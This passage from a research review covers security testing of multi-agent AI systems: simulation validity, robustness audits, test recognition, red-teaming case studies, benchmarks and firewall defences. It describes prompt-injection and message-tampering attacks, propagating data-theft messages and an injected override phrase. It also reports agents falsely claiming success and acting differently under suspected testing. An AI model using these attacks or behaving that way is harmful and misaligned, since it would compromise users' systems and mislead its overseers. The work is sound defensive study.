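How long a test must run depends on how long stored attacks usually stay dormant. If an attack is equally likely to resurface in any hour and the average delay is m, a test has to continue for about 3m after the attack for a 95 percent chance of catching it. The 46-hour delay in the Gemini town is a single observation, so it is weak evidence of the average. Using it as m gives a test of about six days. But even if the average delay were 37 days, one delay in twenty would be 46 hours or shorter, and the test would have to run for about 112 days. Researchers also see only the delays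 that end before the experiment does. The towns continued for about nine days after the phishing attack and three days after the leak, so any longer delays are missing from the record.

Researchers could shorten the wait by counting a harmful entry in memory as a failure even if no agent has acted on it. They could also plant harmless marked notes on the day of the attack and record when agents retrieve them. A hundred such notes would give a far better estimate of ordinary delays than one accidental visit to an old link. Researchers could also copy the agents' memories into new tasks that are likely to trigger retrieval of the stored entries, which might reproduce months of normal use in a few days.

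These methods work less well against an attacker who chooses when the entry takes effect. A note on handling unusually large payments could go unread until the first such payment arrives, so a year-long test without one could find nothing. A rule for when to stop testing would have to count both the days since the attack and the kinds of situation the agents had met in that time. Nobody has a complete list of those situations for agents that can take on almost any task.

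## Whether findings from simulated societies hold outside them

Even a test that runs long enough shows only what happened in a simulated society. Whether the result holds elsewhere depends first on whether the agents are meant to represent people or AI agents like themselves.

### Agents as stand-ins for people and agents as themselves

In a proxy study, LLM agents stand in for people. For example, a researcher might fill a simulated social network with agents playing voters to learn how rumours spread among real voters. In a direct study, the agents are the subject. A company that wants its purchasing agents to trade with other firms' agents might first try them in a test market. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls such simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing". The environment is artificial, but the models, instructions, tools and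 message channels are the ones the company will use. Most research on malicious agents is direct, except where researchers replace the models with rules.

Some criticisms apply only to proxy studies. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) points out that developers check whether agents stay in role and sound plausible, but these checks don't show that the agents make decisions the way people do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) adds that LLM agents may vary less than people, which matters because many collective patterns depend on variety. Researchers can respond by comparing their simulations with real data. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with 30 separate 30-day periods on a real forum, Voat.

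The agents in a direct study should be compared with deployed agents and don't need to resemble people. If ten purchasing agents all fall for the same forged invoice because they run on the same model, their similarity is a real weakness of that society. But deployed agents may use other models, read messier text and face cleverer attackers than the agents in the study.

Other criticisms apply to both kinds of study. The instructions may produce the result, the agents may recognise the test, and a trivial change of format may reverse the outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that patterns arising from interaction are hard to distinguish from behaviour the models learned in training. This problem is most damaging to a proxy study, where a model may be reproducing a textbook result. It matters less in a direct study, because an attack does the same harm whether the agent invented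 or remembered it. Even there, agents that handle a famous scenario well may fail in an unfamiliar one.

### Six principles and how often studies break them

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviewed 576 simulation studies from 350 papers, covering December 2022 to May 2026. PIMMUR stands for the six principles it proposes for simulations of human behaviour. The failure rates below exclude studies that reported too little to be judged.

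| Principle | What it demands | Studies that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ, for example in background, values or role | 14.6% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, not to statistics the researcher supplies | 7.4% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 16.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Instructions don't steer agents towards the expected result | 53.3% |
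| Unawareness | Agents can't work out which experiment they are in | 62.3% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people, not only with a theory | 63.9% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies clearly met all six principles, and 91.1 percent clearly broke at least one. The true failure rates are probably higher, because the instructions that researchers left out may also be flawed.

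The review applied some of the principles leniently. For example, a study passed Profile if its agents had any distinguishing attribute, such as an occupation. The figure for Minimal-Control is the least certain, because six language models judged whether the instructions steered the agents, and they disagreed. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28 percent of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73 percent. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges averaged only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

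The researchers then reran five published experiments with the flaws removed. In one, 30 agents discussed fake news under instructions to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. On average, 56 percent of the agents believed the news at the end, compared with 33 percent without that instruction. In a version of the telephone game, a chain of 15 agents passed on a message under instructions to be as accurate as possible. The meaning faded faster when the researchers removed those instructions.

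Another experiment tested the theory that friendships settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original agents read labels stating who liked whom, and some cited the theory in their reasoning. In the rerun, agents had personalities and had to infer relationships from conversation, and the share of balanced groups fell from 61 to 34 percent. Adding conversation alone made almost no difference. The fall reached 14 points once the agents had personalities and 26 points once the setup no longer revealed the theory. Part of the fall may come from a change in measurement, because the rerun assessed relationships by having a program classify the agents' descriptions as positive or negative.

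In the original version of the fourth experiment, a single agent received a count of how many peers had chosen each answer, although no peers existed. When the agent had to learn the peers' views through discussion, it followed them less often. In the original version of the fifth, new members of a network chose friends after seeing how many friends everyone had, and a few members became very popular. This result held when new members chose after talking to everyone instead.

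Four of the five findings therefore weakened. That proportion can't be generalized to the literature, because the researchers chose experiments that had a known flaw and complete code. The reruns also used old models, such as GPT-3.5.

The review exempts studies of machine societies in their own right, but Minimal-Control and Unawareness matter to them too. Researchers can legitimately instruct a planted attacker to lie, since lying is the condition under study, though the attacker may play the part badly. But an instruction that makes the honest agents unusually trusting or suspicious can produce the result by itself. The review's closest category to research on malicious agents is deception and manipulation, which has 19 studies. Of those it could judge, 72 percent failed Minimal-Control, and the same share failed Unawareness.

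### How far a change of format can move the result

A simulation can meet all six principles and still depend on choices its designer considered irrelevant. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this with two simulations in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) and extended the tests in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026).

In the first simulation, two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The instructions described each agent as a strategic player who wants a high payoff. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when the description was a paragraph and 23.0 percent when it was a bulleted list.

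The largest effect of each change on cooperation, in percentage points, depended heavily on the model:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game's rules | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the game's history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Testing only DeepSeek would have missed most of the problem, and testing a single agent against a script would have understated it. Against four scripted opponents, switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, about a third of the change when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Two other models were also more sensitive to the switch when their agents played each other, while DeepSeek's agents were slightly less sensitive.

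The second simulation was a social network of 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation. When the descriptions were rewritten from bullets to prose, GPT-5.2's agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7 percent of the time, but directed it at the same target only 55.1 percent of the time. They also engaged more with the opposing camp, which lowered the network's assortativity, a measure of how much agents interact with those who share their views, by 0.194. In the earlier paper, starting with a network more sorted by opinion had raised the same measure by 0.145. Changing the format of the descriptions can thus affect results as much as changing the society itself.

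The audits don't fully agree. With GPT-5.2, the earlier paper found that assortativity depended on the number of posts shown to each agent but not on how often agents became active. The later paper found the reverse. The settings may have differed, but researchers deciding what to check would have chosen differently depending on which paper they relied on.

Neither paper included an attacker, so their results don't show how much a change of format would affect attack success rates. But many of the defences and topologies that researchers compare differ by only 5 to 15 points, and a change of format could easily account for gaps of that size.

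### Societies that mix models

In the audits by Ye and colleagues, every agent in a society ran on the same model, whereas agents in an open population run on many. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built a social network whose agents ran on two, three or four models. They took the agents' personas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rotated the models among the personas. This let them estimate separately how much the model and the persona affected the number of comments an agent's posts received.

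| Models in the network | Agents | Variation explained by the model | Variation explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 30 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

In networks that combined GPT-OSS-20B with one or two other models, the agents running on GPT-OSS-20B received the most comments in 94 percent of runs. The same persona received 23 percent fewer comments per post when running on Magistral Small than on GPT-OSS-20B.

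It is less certain that the effect grows with the number of models than that it exists. Runs with more models also had more agents, which may explain part of the increase. The runs with four models used only two random seeds and left out one of the five models in the study.

The model's influence on attention came almost entirely through its writing. Once Roytburg and Ippolito accounted for the style and length of the posts, the model explained at most 1 percent more of the variation. An attacker could therefore gain attention by choosing a popular model or perhaps by imitating its style. A test in which all agents share one model can't measure that advantage.

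### What an audit consists of

Ye and colleagues provide a checklist called TRAILS. It lists eight features of the simulated society that researchers could vary, such as the model, the agents' memory and the network. It also lists five ways to present the same society differently, such as the format of the text or the order of the instructions. An audit then has five steps, shown here for an invented claim about fraud:

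1. State the claim. For example, "If members warn each other, fewer than 5 percent lose money."
2. Choose what to vary, and decide which changes are relevant to the claim. The number of fraudsters is relevant, and the use of bullets in the instructions is not.
3. Write down in advance what would count as the claim surviving, such as losses below 5 percent in every version.
4. Run the versions and report how far the result moved.
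5. Restrict the claim to the conditions in which it held.

How to judge a claim depends on which changes make it fail. If it fails only with more than ten fraudsters, it is limited in scope but still useful. If it fails when bullets replace prose, it depends on the implementation and provides little evidence about fraud. A claim that holds in every version is robust within the conditions tested, and the remaining cases are inconclusive.

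One objection is that every science has results that depend on design choices. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have developed standard checks for this reason. Social scientists, for example, repeat an analysis under many reasonable sets of choices. Simulations with language models need their own checks because so many of the choices concern wording.

Critics also argue that LLM agents aren't people, so simulations should only suggest hypotheses. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers already use simulations to evaluate public policy, and that stronger claims should require more extensive audits. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a result can pass every audit and still be wrong about people. The objection is much weaker against direct studies, which make claims about the simulated agents themselves.

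The last objection is that the audit takes too much computation. TRAILS has 12 dimensions besides the model. Trying two alternatives for each, one at a time, gives 25 versions including the original, or 3,000 runs with 30 repetitions and four models. Testing every combination would take about 64 million runs. Ye and colleagues recommend testing the choices most likely to affect the claim and listing the rest as untested. That is reasonable for a short game, but for a world as large as Emergence AI's towns, even the 3,000 runs would take about 18 trillion tokens. Researchers who build such worlds could run the audit on smaller copies, but they would then have to show that sensitivity doesn't change with size.

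### Each world counts once

Repeating a simulation matters because agents in one run share a history. If an early rumour makes all hundred agents suspicious, they amount to a single observation of that rumour's effect. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets recorded in one run of a simulated network, which amount to one experiment observed a million times.

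Educational researchers have the same problem with pupils in one class. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction. With m agents in each of k worlds, and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of agents in the same world, the agents carry as much information as

n = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Eight worlds of ten agents, the size of the Emergence AI experiment, contain 80 agents. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 80/5.5, or about 15. Putting a thousand agents in each world would raise this only to 16, whereas running eight more worlds of ten would double it to 29.

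Correlations in education are mostly between 0 and 0.2, so 0.5 is high, but attacks that spread can produce correlations near that level. Suppose an outbreak dies out in a fifth of worlds and compromises 80 percent of the agents in the others, as in the simple epidemic model with a reproduction number of 5. The correlation is then 0.44, because whether an agent is compromised depends heavily on whether the outbreak took hold in its world.

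Conversation without an attacker seems to produce weaker correlations. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, put eight copies of one model in each world and had them discuss a budget for 30 rounds. The agents completed a personality questionnaire before and after the discussion. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of agents that read the same briefing but talked to nobody. The answers of agents that spent the time writing alone shifted about three quarters as much, so the researchers couldn't establish how much the conversation itself contributed.

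However, a shift in the average doesn't make agents in the same world more alike. The measured correlation between them is better evidence of how alike they are, and it ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 across the conditions in the main comparison. At 0.13, the 80 agents in the example would provide about as much information as 37 independent agents. Since nobody knows the correlation in advance, the safest method is to summarise each world in one number, such as the share of agents compromised, and compare those numbers across worlds.

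### Agents that recognise a test

When the PIMMUR researchers showed six recent models the instructions from the 576 studies, the models identified the experiment in 65.2 percent of cases. Older models identified it in 50.8 percent of cases in a pilot, but that pilot used a different and much smaller set of papers, so newer models may not be better at this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that they are. It asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given a random record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time. Within each company's range, the newest model did best.

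These experiments measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted and act differently. Evidence on the second question is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. The gap might instead arise because obvious dangers prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model suspected a test, considered refusing to pour a liquid, and then poured it because it guessed that the test required it.

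*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

An agent that suspects it is in a test could tell the rest of the society. *SayDo* found signs of suspicion in 6 percent of the episodes in which the model kept acting and seeing the results. If each of ten agents independently had a 6 percent chance of suspecting a test, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one did. It is also unclear which way this would bias the results. Honest agents might become more careful, which would make the society look safer than it is, or an agent that believes nothing is real might join an attack it would otherwise refuse.

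More realistic tests make agents less likely to recognize that they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared three measures of test recognition in GPT-5.2. In simulations of ordinary use, all three were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use, generally much closer than in handcrafted tests. But attacks are unusual, so agents in a realistic society may still suspect a test when a hostile message arrives. Researchers could check for this by sending some societies a harmless message instead, as a control, and comparing how often agents mention a test.

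### Results that nobody can repeat

Companies regularly update or retire the models they offer online, so a later researcher may be unable to repeat an experiment even with the original code. A model can also change during a study. In one of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, the DeepSeek agents that talked used a different model identifier from those that didn't, and nobody had recorded the exact versions. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from the model rather than the conversation.

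Researchers can avoid having a model updated or withdrawn by using one whose weights they can download and keep. But this excludes many of the strongest models, whose behaviour matters most. With a hosted model, researchers can record its exact version and run all conditions in random order over the same days, so that an update affects every condition equally. If they save every message, others can check the analysis after the model is gone, but can't try a new attack on it.

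Learning whether an old result still holds is also more useful than repeating it exactly. The teams in Hagag's study, for example, completed far fewer harmful tasks with a newer model. A study is more valuable if others can run the same test on each new model.

### What a security study should report

Many studies in the PIMMUR review published only part of their instructions, and some links to code led to empty folders. For others to check a claim that a society withstands an attack, the study should include:

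- the threat model, and the level of harm that counts as failure, both fixed before the first run
- the full instructions for honest and malicious agents, and the attack messages, if necessary only for vetted researchers
- the exact version of each model, the dates of the runs and the mix of models in each world
- the result of every world, including those without an attack and those that crashed
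- the changes of format, model and design that the researchers tried, how far each moved the result, and which they left untested
- how often agents mentioned a test, and whether the result differs in worlds where none did
- the complete record of messages, actions and memories.

The number of simulated worlds limits how strong a claim can be, however many agents each world contains. If an attack fails in all 30 worlds of an experiment, its true success rate could still be almost 10 percent. Researchers could test whether that upper bound holds in other setups by running separate batches of worlds with different instructions or models.

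The study could also make a prediction that others can test on deployed agents without causing harm. For example, it might predict what share of the agents in a real marketplace will forward a harmless marked message within a week. If the simulation puts the share at 5 percent and a test in the marketplace finds 40 percent, the simulation has left out something that affects how attacks spread.

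## Adversarial testing of multi-agent systems

Adversarial testing, which researchers often call red-teaming, is the search for the worst-case attack on an agent society before an attacker finds it. An average success rate can hide that attack. Suppose nine of ten kinds of hostile message never work on a society and the tenth always does. An experiment that samples the ten kinds at random will find a success rate of about 10 percent, but an attacker who knows the tenth kind will succeed every time.

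He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS*, write the search as a maximisation problem. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for

arg max E(s, G) over all s in Θ,

which means the s with the highest score E(s, G). Here s is whatever the attacker can change, such as a message or a tool, Θ is the set of changes within its power, G is its goal, and E measures how far the attack achieves that goal. An ordinary experiment would average E over a sample of attacks.

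Nobody can search all of Θ when s is free text, so the best attack found so far gives only a lower bound on the worst case. One successful attack proves that the society can fail under the stated threat model, but failed attacks don't prove that it is safe. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) recommends red-teaming for finding unknown weaknesses because a single counterexample is often sufficient.

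A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. The society may have resisted it, but the attack may also have been poorly designed, or the agents may have been too incompetent to carry out the harmful task. Testers can largely rule out the last two explanations by showing that the same attack works on an undefended copy of the society.

### The steps of a test

Testers first define the threat model, including what the attacker knows. A black-box attacker knows no more than an ordinary user, while a white-box attacker knows everything, including the models' internal parameters. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between these two. For example, such an attacker might use the job titles in a team of software agents to guess which agents pass work to which. Surviving a white-box attack is better evidence of security than surviving a black-box one, because the attacker knew more.

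The next choice is where the attack enters:

- **A member.** The tester rewrites an agent's instructions or replaces its model.
- **A message channel.** The tester alters what one agent receives from the others.
- **Shared memory.** The tester plants a false entry for agents to retrieve later.
- **Outside content.** The tester controls a web page, a file or a tool that the agents use.

One attack can pass through several stages before it does damage. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a forged security report that labels one of a company's own servers as hostile. An analyst agent reads the report and stores the claim, and the company later blocks its own server. A test that ended once the agent had read the report would miss the damage.

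Testers then search for attacks. They can write them by hand, or have a language model propose an attack, read the society's response and write a better one. With white-box access, they can also use an algorithm to adjust the text step by step to raise the chance of a harmful reply. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes automated red-teaming of production agents in sandboxes, with AI agents doing much of the research. A report of a failed search should state how many attempts were made, since ten thousand failed attempts are much stronger evidence of robustness than ten.

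Testers prefer to score an attack with a program that checks whether the harm occurred, for example whether money left an account. Some harms, such as misleading answers, need a human or a language model to judge them, and either can make mistakes.

Finally, testers add a defence and repeat the search with an adaptive attacker, like the stubborn agent that earned a high trust score before it began to lie. If they only rerun the old attacks, they learn only whether the defence stops attacks that weren't designed to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training.

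### A web page that takes over a team

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested teams of agents built with three widely used frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. All the agents were honest. The attacker controlled only a web page or file that the user asked the team to read, and wanted the team to run a program that would give the attacker control of the user's computer. For the tests, the researchers changed the last step so that the team left a harmless marker that a program could count.

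The page displayed a false error message. The browsing agent reported it to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work. The orchestrator treated this as a fellow agent's report of a technical problem and told another agent to apply the suggested fix, which was to run the attacker's program. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a trusted party that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

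The paper reports that the attack worked 45 to 64 percent of the time on average, depending on the orchestrator, though the simple means of its rates for individual models are mostly higher, at 48.5 to 76.5 percent. In one arrangement, teams running on GPT-4o mini ran the program in all 60 attempts. Older prompt injections succeeded at most 1 percent of the time, so a tester who tried only those would have judged the same teams almost immune.

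Where the attack was placed mattered just as much. With GPT-4o, the team of MetaGPT agents ran the program in 8 percent of attempts when the attack was in a local file and 90 percent when it was on a web page.

Testing the models alone would also have been misleading. Teams running on GPT-4o never ran the program when users asked for it openly, but ran it in 58 to 90 percent of attempts after reading the malicious page. In one run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the agent that reads files wrote it, with a comment warning against running it, and another agent then ran it. In other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator.

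The models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The cause may persist, because an orchestrator has to rely on other agents' reports to recover from ordinary errors. A more capable orchestrator didn't make teams safer in this study either. When the attacker used a web page to steal data, teams carried out the theft 18 to 27 percent of the time with GPT-4o as orchestrator and 3 to 18 percent with GPT-4o mini, probably because the theft took several steps.

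### Tampering with one agent's messages

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker that could read and change the messages sent to one victim agent but couldn't alter the agents themselves or see how the team was organised. The attacker was a language model that, after each exchange, assessed how well its last instruction had worked and wrote a new one.

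The researchers tested teams built with the AutoGen and Camel frameworks, and ran all agents on GPT-4o. The table shows some of the success rates for AutoGen.

| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | All connected | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer to a biology question | 93% | 41% | 44% | 52% |
| Add an unwanted function to a program | 95% | 90% | 96% | 83% |
| Make the team refuse a biology question | 96% | 94% | 95% | 89% |

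Across both frameworks and all tasks, the rates ranged from 41 to 99 percent. In the chain, the victim was the second of three agents and the third submitted the answer, so no agent that knew the original answer could correct the submitted one. In the other arrangements, agents could contradict the victim, but they had less reason to object to the unwanted function because the rest of the program still worked.

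The comparison between topologies is only rough. The teams differed in size, and in the fully connected and random teams a separate model read the discussion and chose the final answer, which could account for part of the difference.

The result also depends on the attacker being able to alter messages unnoticed. Signed messages, as in the Byzantine generals problem, would stop this attack at the first step if the victim checked the signatures.

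### Benchmarks with more than one agent

A benchmark fixes the tasks, the attacks and the scoring so that researchers can compare systems. *TAMAS* tests teams of four agents in five fields, including finance and healthcare. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner, which divides up the user's task, and an executor, which carries out the steps. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) uses a third benchmark, ConVerse, in which a user's assistant deals with a company's agent.

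| Benchmark | Attack cases | How it scores an attack | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TAMAS* | 300, plus 100 harmless tasks | A language model reads the log, with checks on which tools the agents used | Defences, adaptive attackers |
| PEAR | 120 direct attacks and 1,680 pairs of a user task and an attack | A program checks for the harmful action, the leaked data or a timeout | Larger groups, collusion, defences |
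| ConVerse | 864 in travel, property and insurance | A language model compares the outcome with written criteria | Groups of outside agents, collusion |

In *TAMAS*, the most effective attacks were simple. Requests that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded 78 to 82 percent of the time on average in the three AutoGen arrangements. Instructions hidden in tool output succeeded 27 to 56 percent of the time, and pairs of colluding agents only 3 to 13 percent.

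The low success rate for collusion is poor evidence that the teams resisted it. With GPT-4o and a central orchestrator, the judge recorded success in 2 percent of collusion cases, an unsuccessful attempt in 98 percent and a refusal in none. Often only one of the two colluders did its part, which counted as a failure.

An attack by a Byzantine agent counts as successful if the agent makes the team fail. But with one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the team under a central orchestrator completed only 21 percent of harmless tasks without an attack, so the judge has to decide whether the team would have failed anyway. Each model also faced only 50 cases per type of attack, so each rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

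Dong and colleagues tested teams of agents built on newer models. When the attacker posed as the user, teams using GPT-5 models carried out 81 to 85 percent of the harmful actions, and teams using Gemini 2.5 models carried out 84 to 93 percent. In another test, the attacker tampered with messages while the team worked on a genuine task. In the GPT teams, attacks on the planner's input led to the harmful action 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for attacks on the executor's instructions, because the planner's mistakes affect every later step. In the Gemini teams, the gap was only 3 percentage points.

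The paper also concludes that teams that are better at their work are easier to attack, but the evidence is weak. The paper has three pairs of models per company, and in its main example the attack success rates are 82.5 and 81.0 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

Neither study searches for the best attack against each team of agents. Dong and colleagues adapted the wording to each family of models by hand, but the harmful tasks were fixed. The scores therefore show how systems cope with a standard set of attacks, which developers can prepare for. In *TAMAS* and PEAR, a single operator also runs the whole team, so they don't test how agents run by different operators decide whom to trust.

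### Red-teaming live groups

Human testers can try attacks that a benchmark's designers didn't think of. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and full access to their own virtual machines, and could talk to people and to some of the other agents on Discord.

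The researchers describe eleven kinds of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information and passed unsafe practices on to each other. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Agents also reported finishing tasks when the machine's state showed they hadn't, so testers can't rely on an agent's own account when scoring an attack.

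The paper also describes five cases in which the agents resisted attacks. In one, an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email, and in another, agents coordinated their response to a suspicious request. These reports are useful because studies that publish only successful attacks make every society look equally weak. But the cases are examples from open-ended exploration, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. The agents' software also changed partway through the two weeks. People started most of the agents' actions, so the group was less autonomous than many agent societies will be.

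Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) covers a larger population, an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for human owners. They had already been posting, trading and voting on each other's posts for weeks. The testers found four kinds of attack that they say nobody could reproduce by testing agents in isolation:

- A message that told each recipient to reveal private data and pass the message on reached all six agents in the test group. It circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls at the victims' expense.
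- The attacker persuaded one agent to accuse another falsely and nudged a few more to agree. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence.
- Three false identities claimed to be conducting an audit and named each other as references. Victims who tried to check the claim asked the attacker's other accounts.
- The attacker asked one agent to welcome another and report back. The first agent rewrote the request as a friendly questionnaire and obtained details of the other owner's medical schedule.

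In the third case, caution made things worse. A test that asks only whether an agent seeks confirmation would give the victims full marks.

Some agents began to defend themselves. One wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. This was good for the platform but complicated the testing, because each attack changed the society that the next one faced. A late attack may fail only because of an earlier one, so the results might depend on the order of the attacks. Testers can avoid this by restoring a saved copy of the society before each attempt, but not on a platform that people are using.

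### What a firewall's score says about untried attacks

Abdelnabi and colleagues used ConVerse to test a two-layer defence. The first layer converts every message from the outside agent into a form with fixed fields, such as price and number of stars. An ordinary program checks each field and replaces names with labels, so a hotel called "ignore your instructions" reaches the assistant as "hotel_3". The second layer makes the user's data less precise before the assistant sees it, for example by turning a home address into "the Paris area".

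With GPT-5, the two layers cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 85 to 10 percent across the three domains, and the success rate of attacks meant to manipulate the assistant from 60 to 3 percent. The assistant did its work about as well as before. In the travel domain, the researchers also tested each layer separately.

| Defence (GPT-5, travel) | Privacy attacks that succeed | Manipulation attacks that succeed |
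|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Less precise data only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Fixed fields only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

On privacy, the two layers seem to fail almost independently. One lets through about 33 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the other about 23 percent. If their failures were independent, the original 88.5 percent success rate would fall to 6.8 percent (0.33 × 0.23 × 88.5), which is close to the measured 7.8 percent. But this estimate applies to attacks that weren't selected for getting past both layers. An adaptive attacker would look for attacks that do, and if one worked reliably, multiplying the two rates would no longer predict the success rate.

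The rules were derived partly from a sample of ConVerse's own attacks, so the percentages don't show how well the rules would work against new kinds of attack. There is evidence that they work nearly as well for new users facing familiar attacks. Among users whose data wasn't used to derive them, 9.1 percent of privacy attacks succeeded, compared with 6.4 percent among the others.

The design itself gives a better reason for confidence. If the assistant never receives free text from outside, no wording can persuade it. Like a theorem, this argument covers untried attacks but depends on assumptions that an attacker can try to get around.

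About three quarters of the manipulations that still succeeded were offers of real products that the user didn't need. Such offers fit the form perfectly, so an attacker who knew this would make only offers of this kind, and its success rate could be far above 3 percent. The researchers also exclude false data in valid fields, such as an invented price, and admit that the firewall may make this fraud harder to spot because it removes the sales talk that might raise suspicion. They note that several imprecise facts may together identify a person, and that the design protects one conversation at a time. Outside agents that each ask for something harmless could still combine the answers.

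### No success in 300 attempts

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994.

The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. After n failed attempts, the upper bound at this confidence level is approximately 3/n.

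Small tests give much less information about how often attacks succeed. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a subset of 24 attacks to check how many examples the firewall's rules required. With the original rules, none of the 12 privacy attacks succeeded, which is compatible with any success rate up to 22 percent. In the full set of travel attacks, 7.8 percent succeeded, and at that rate there is a 38 percent chance that 12 attempts would all fail.

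The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 attempts are 30 messages sent ten times each, and the society always responds to the same message in the same way, there are only 30 observations. Attempts on a live platform where agents warn each other aren't independent either.

Even a limit of 1 percent may be too high if the attacker can retry hundreds of times.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the sample. Suppose one wording in a thousand always works and the rest never do. A random sample of 300 wordings would miss all the working ones 74 percent of the time, and the testers would then report a success rate below 1 percent. That would be correct for random wordings, but an attacker who tries 3,000 wordings on a private copy of the society has a 95 percent chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time. Running their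 own search, with at least as large a budget as the attacker's, would help the testers more than adding random samples.

### Too many combinations to test

The discussion so far concerns one society with fixed members. Testing each member separately can't show that a society is safe, because agents that are safe alone may be unsafe together. The number of groups to test grows quickly with the number of agents, and the table gives these numbers for 100 agents.

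| Size of group | Number of groups | Groups to retest when one agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 4,851 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 3,764,376 |

Testing every group of five in a population of 100 agents would take about 143 years at one minute per group. A real test would also have to vary the entry point, the attacker's goal and what the agents remember. In an open population, agents also join or change their models all the time.

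Testers can reduce the number of runs by testing agents in larger groups, since a run with ten agents includes 45 pairs. For a population of 100 agents, at least 110 such runs are needed to include every pair, at least 1,348 to include every group of three, and at least 298,760 to include every group of five. Even then, putting five agents in the same run doesn't ensure that they interact in the way an attack requires.

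If every unsafe society contained a small unsafe group, testers would not need to test larger groups. Spera's minimally unsafe sets identify such groups for capabilities, since a set of two or three capabilities needs at most two or three agents to supply it. Persuasion may depend on larger groups. The false accusation on Microsoft's platform gained force as dozens of agents joined in, and in the naming experiment a convention changed only when enough agents opposed it. A test with five agents might not show either effect. Nobody knows how large a test group must be before its safety is evidence about the society it came from.

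## Observation of agents on open platforms

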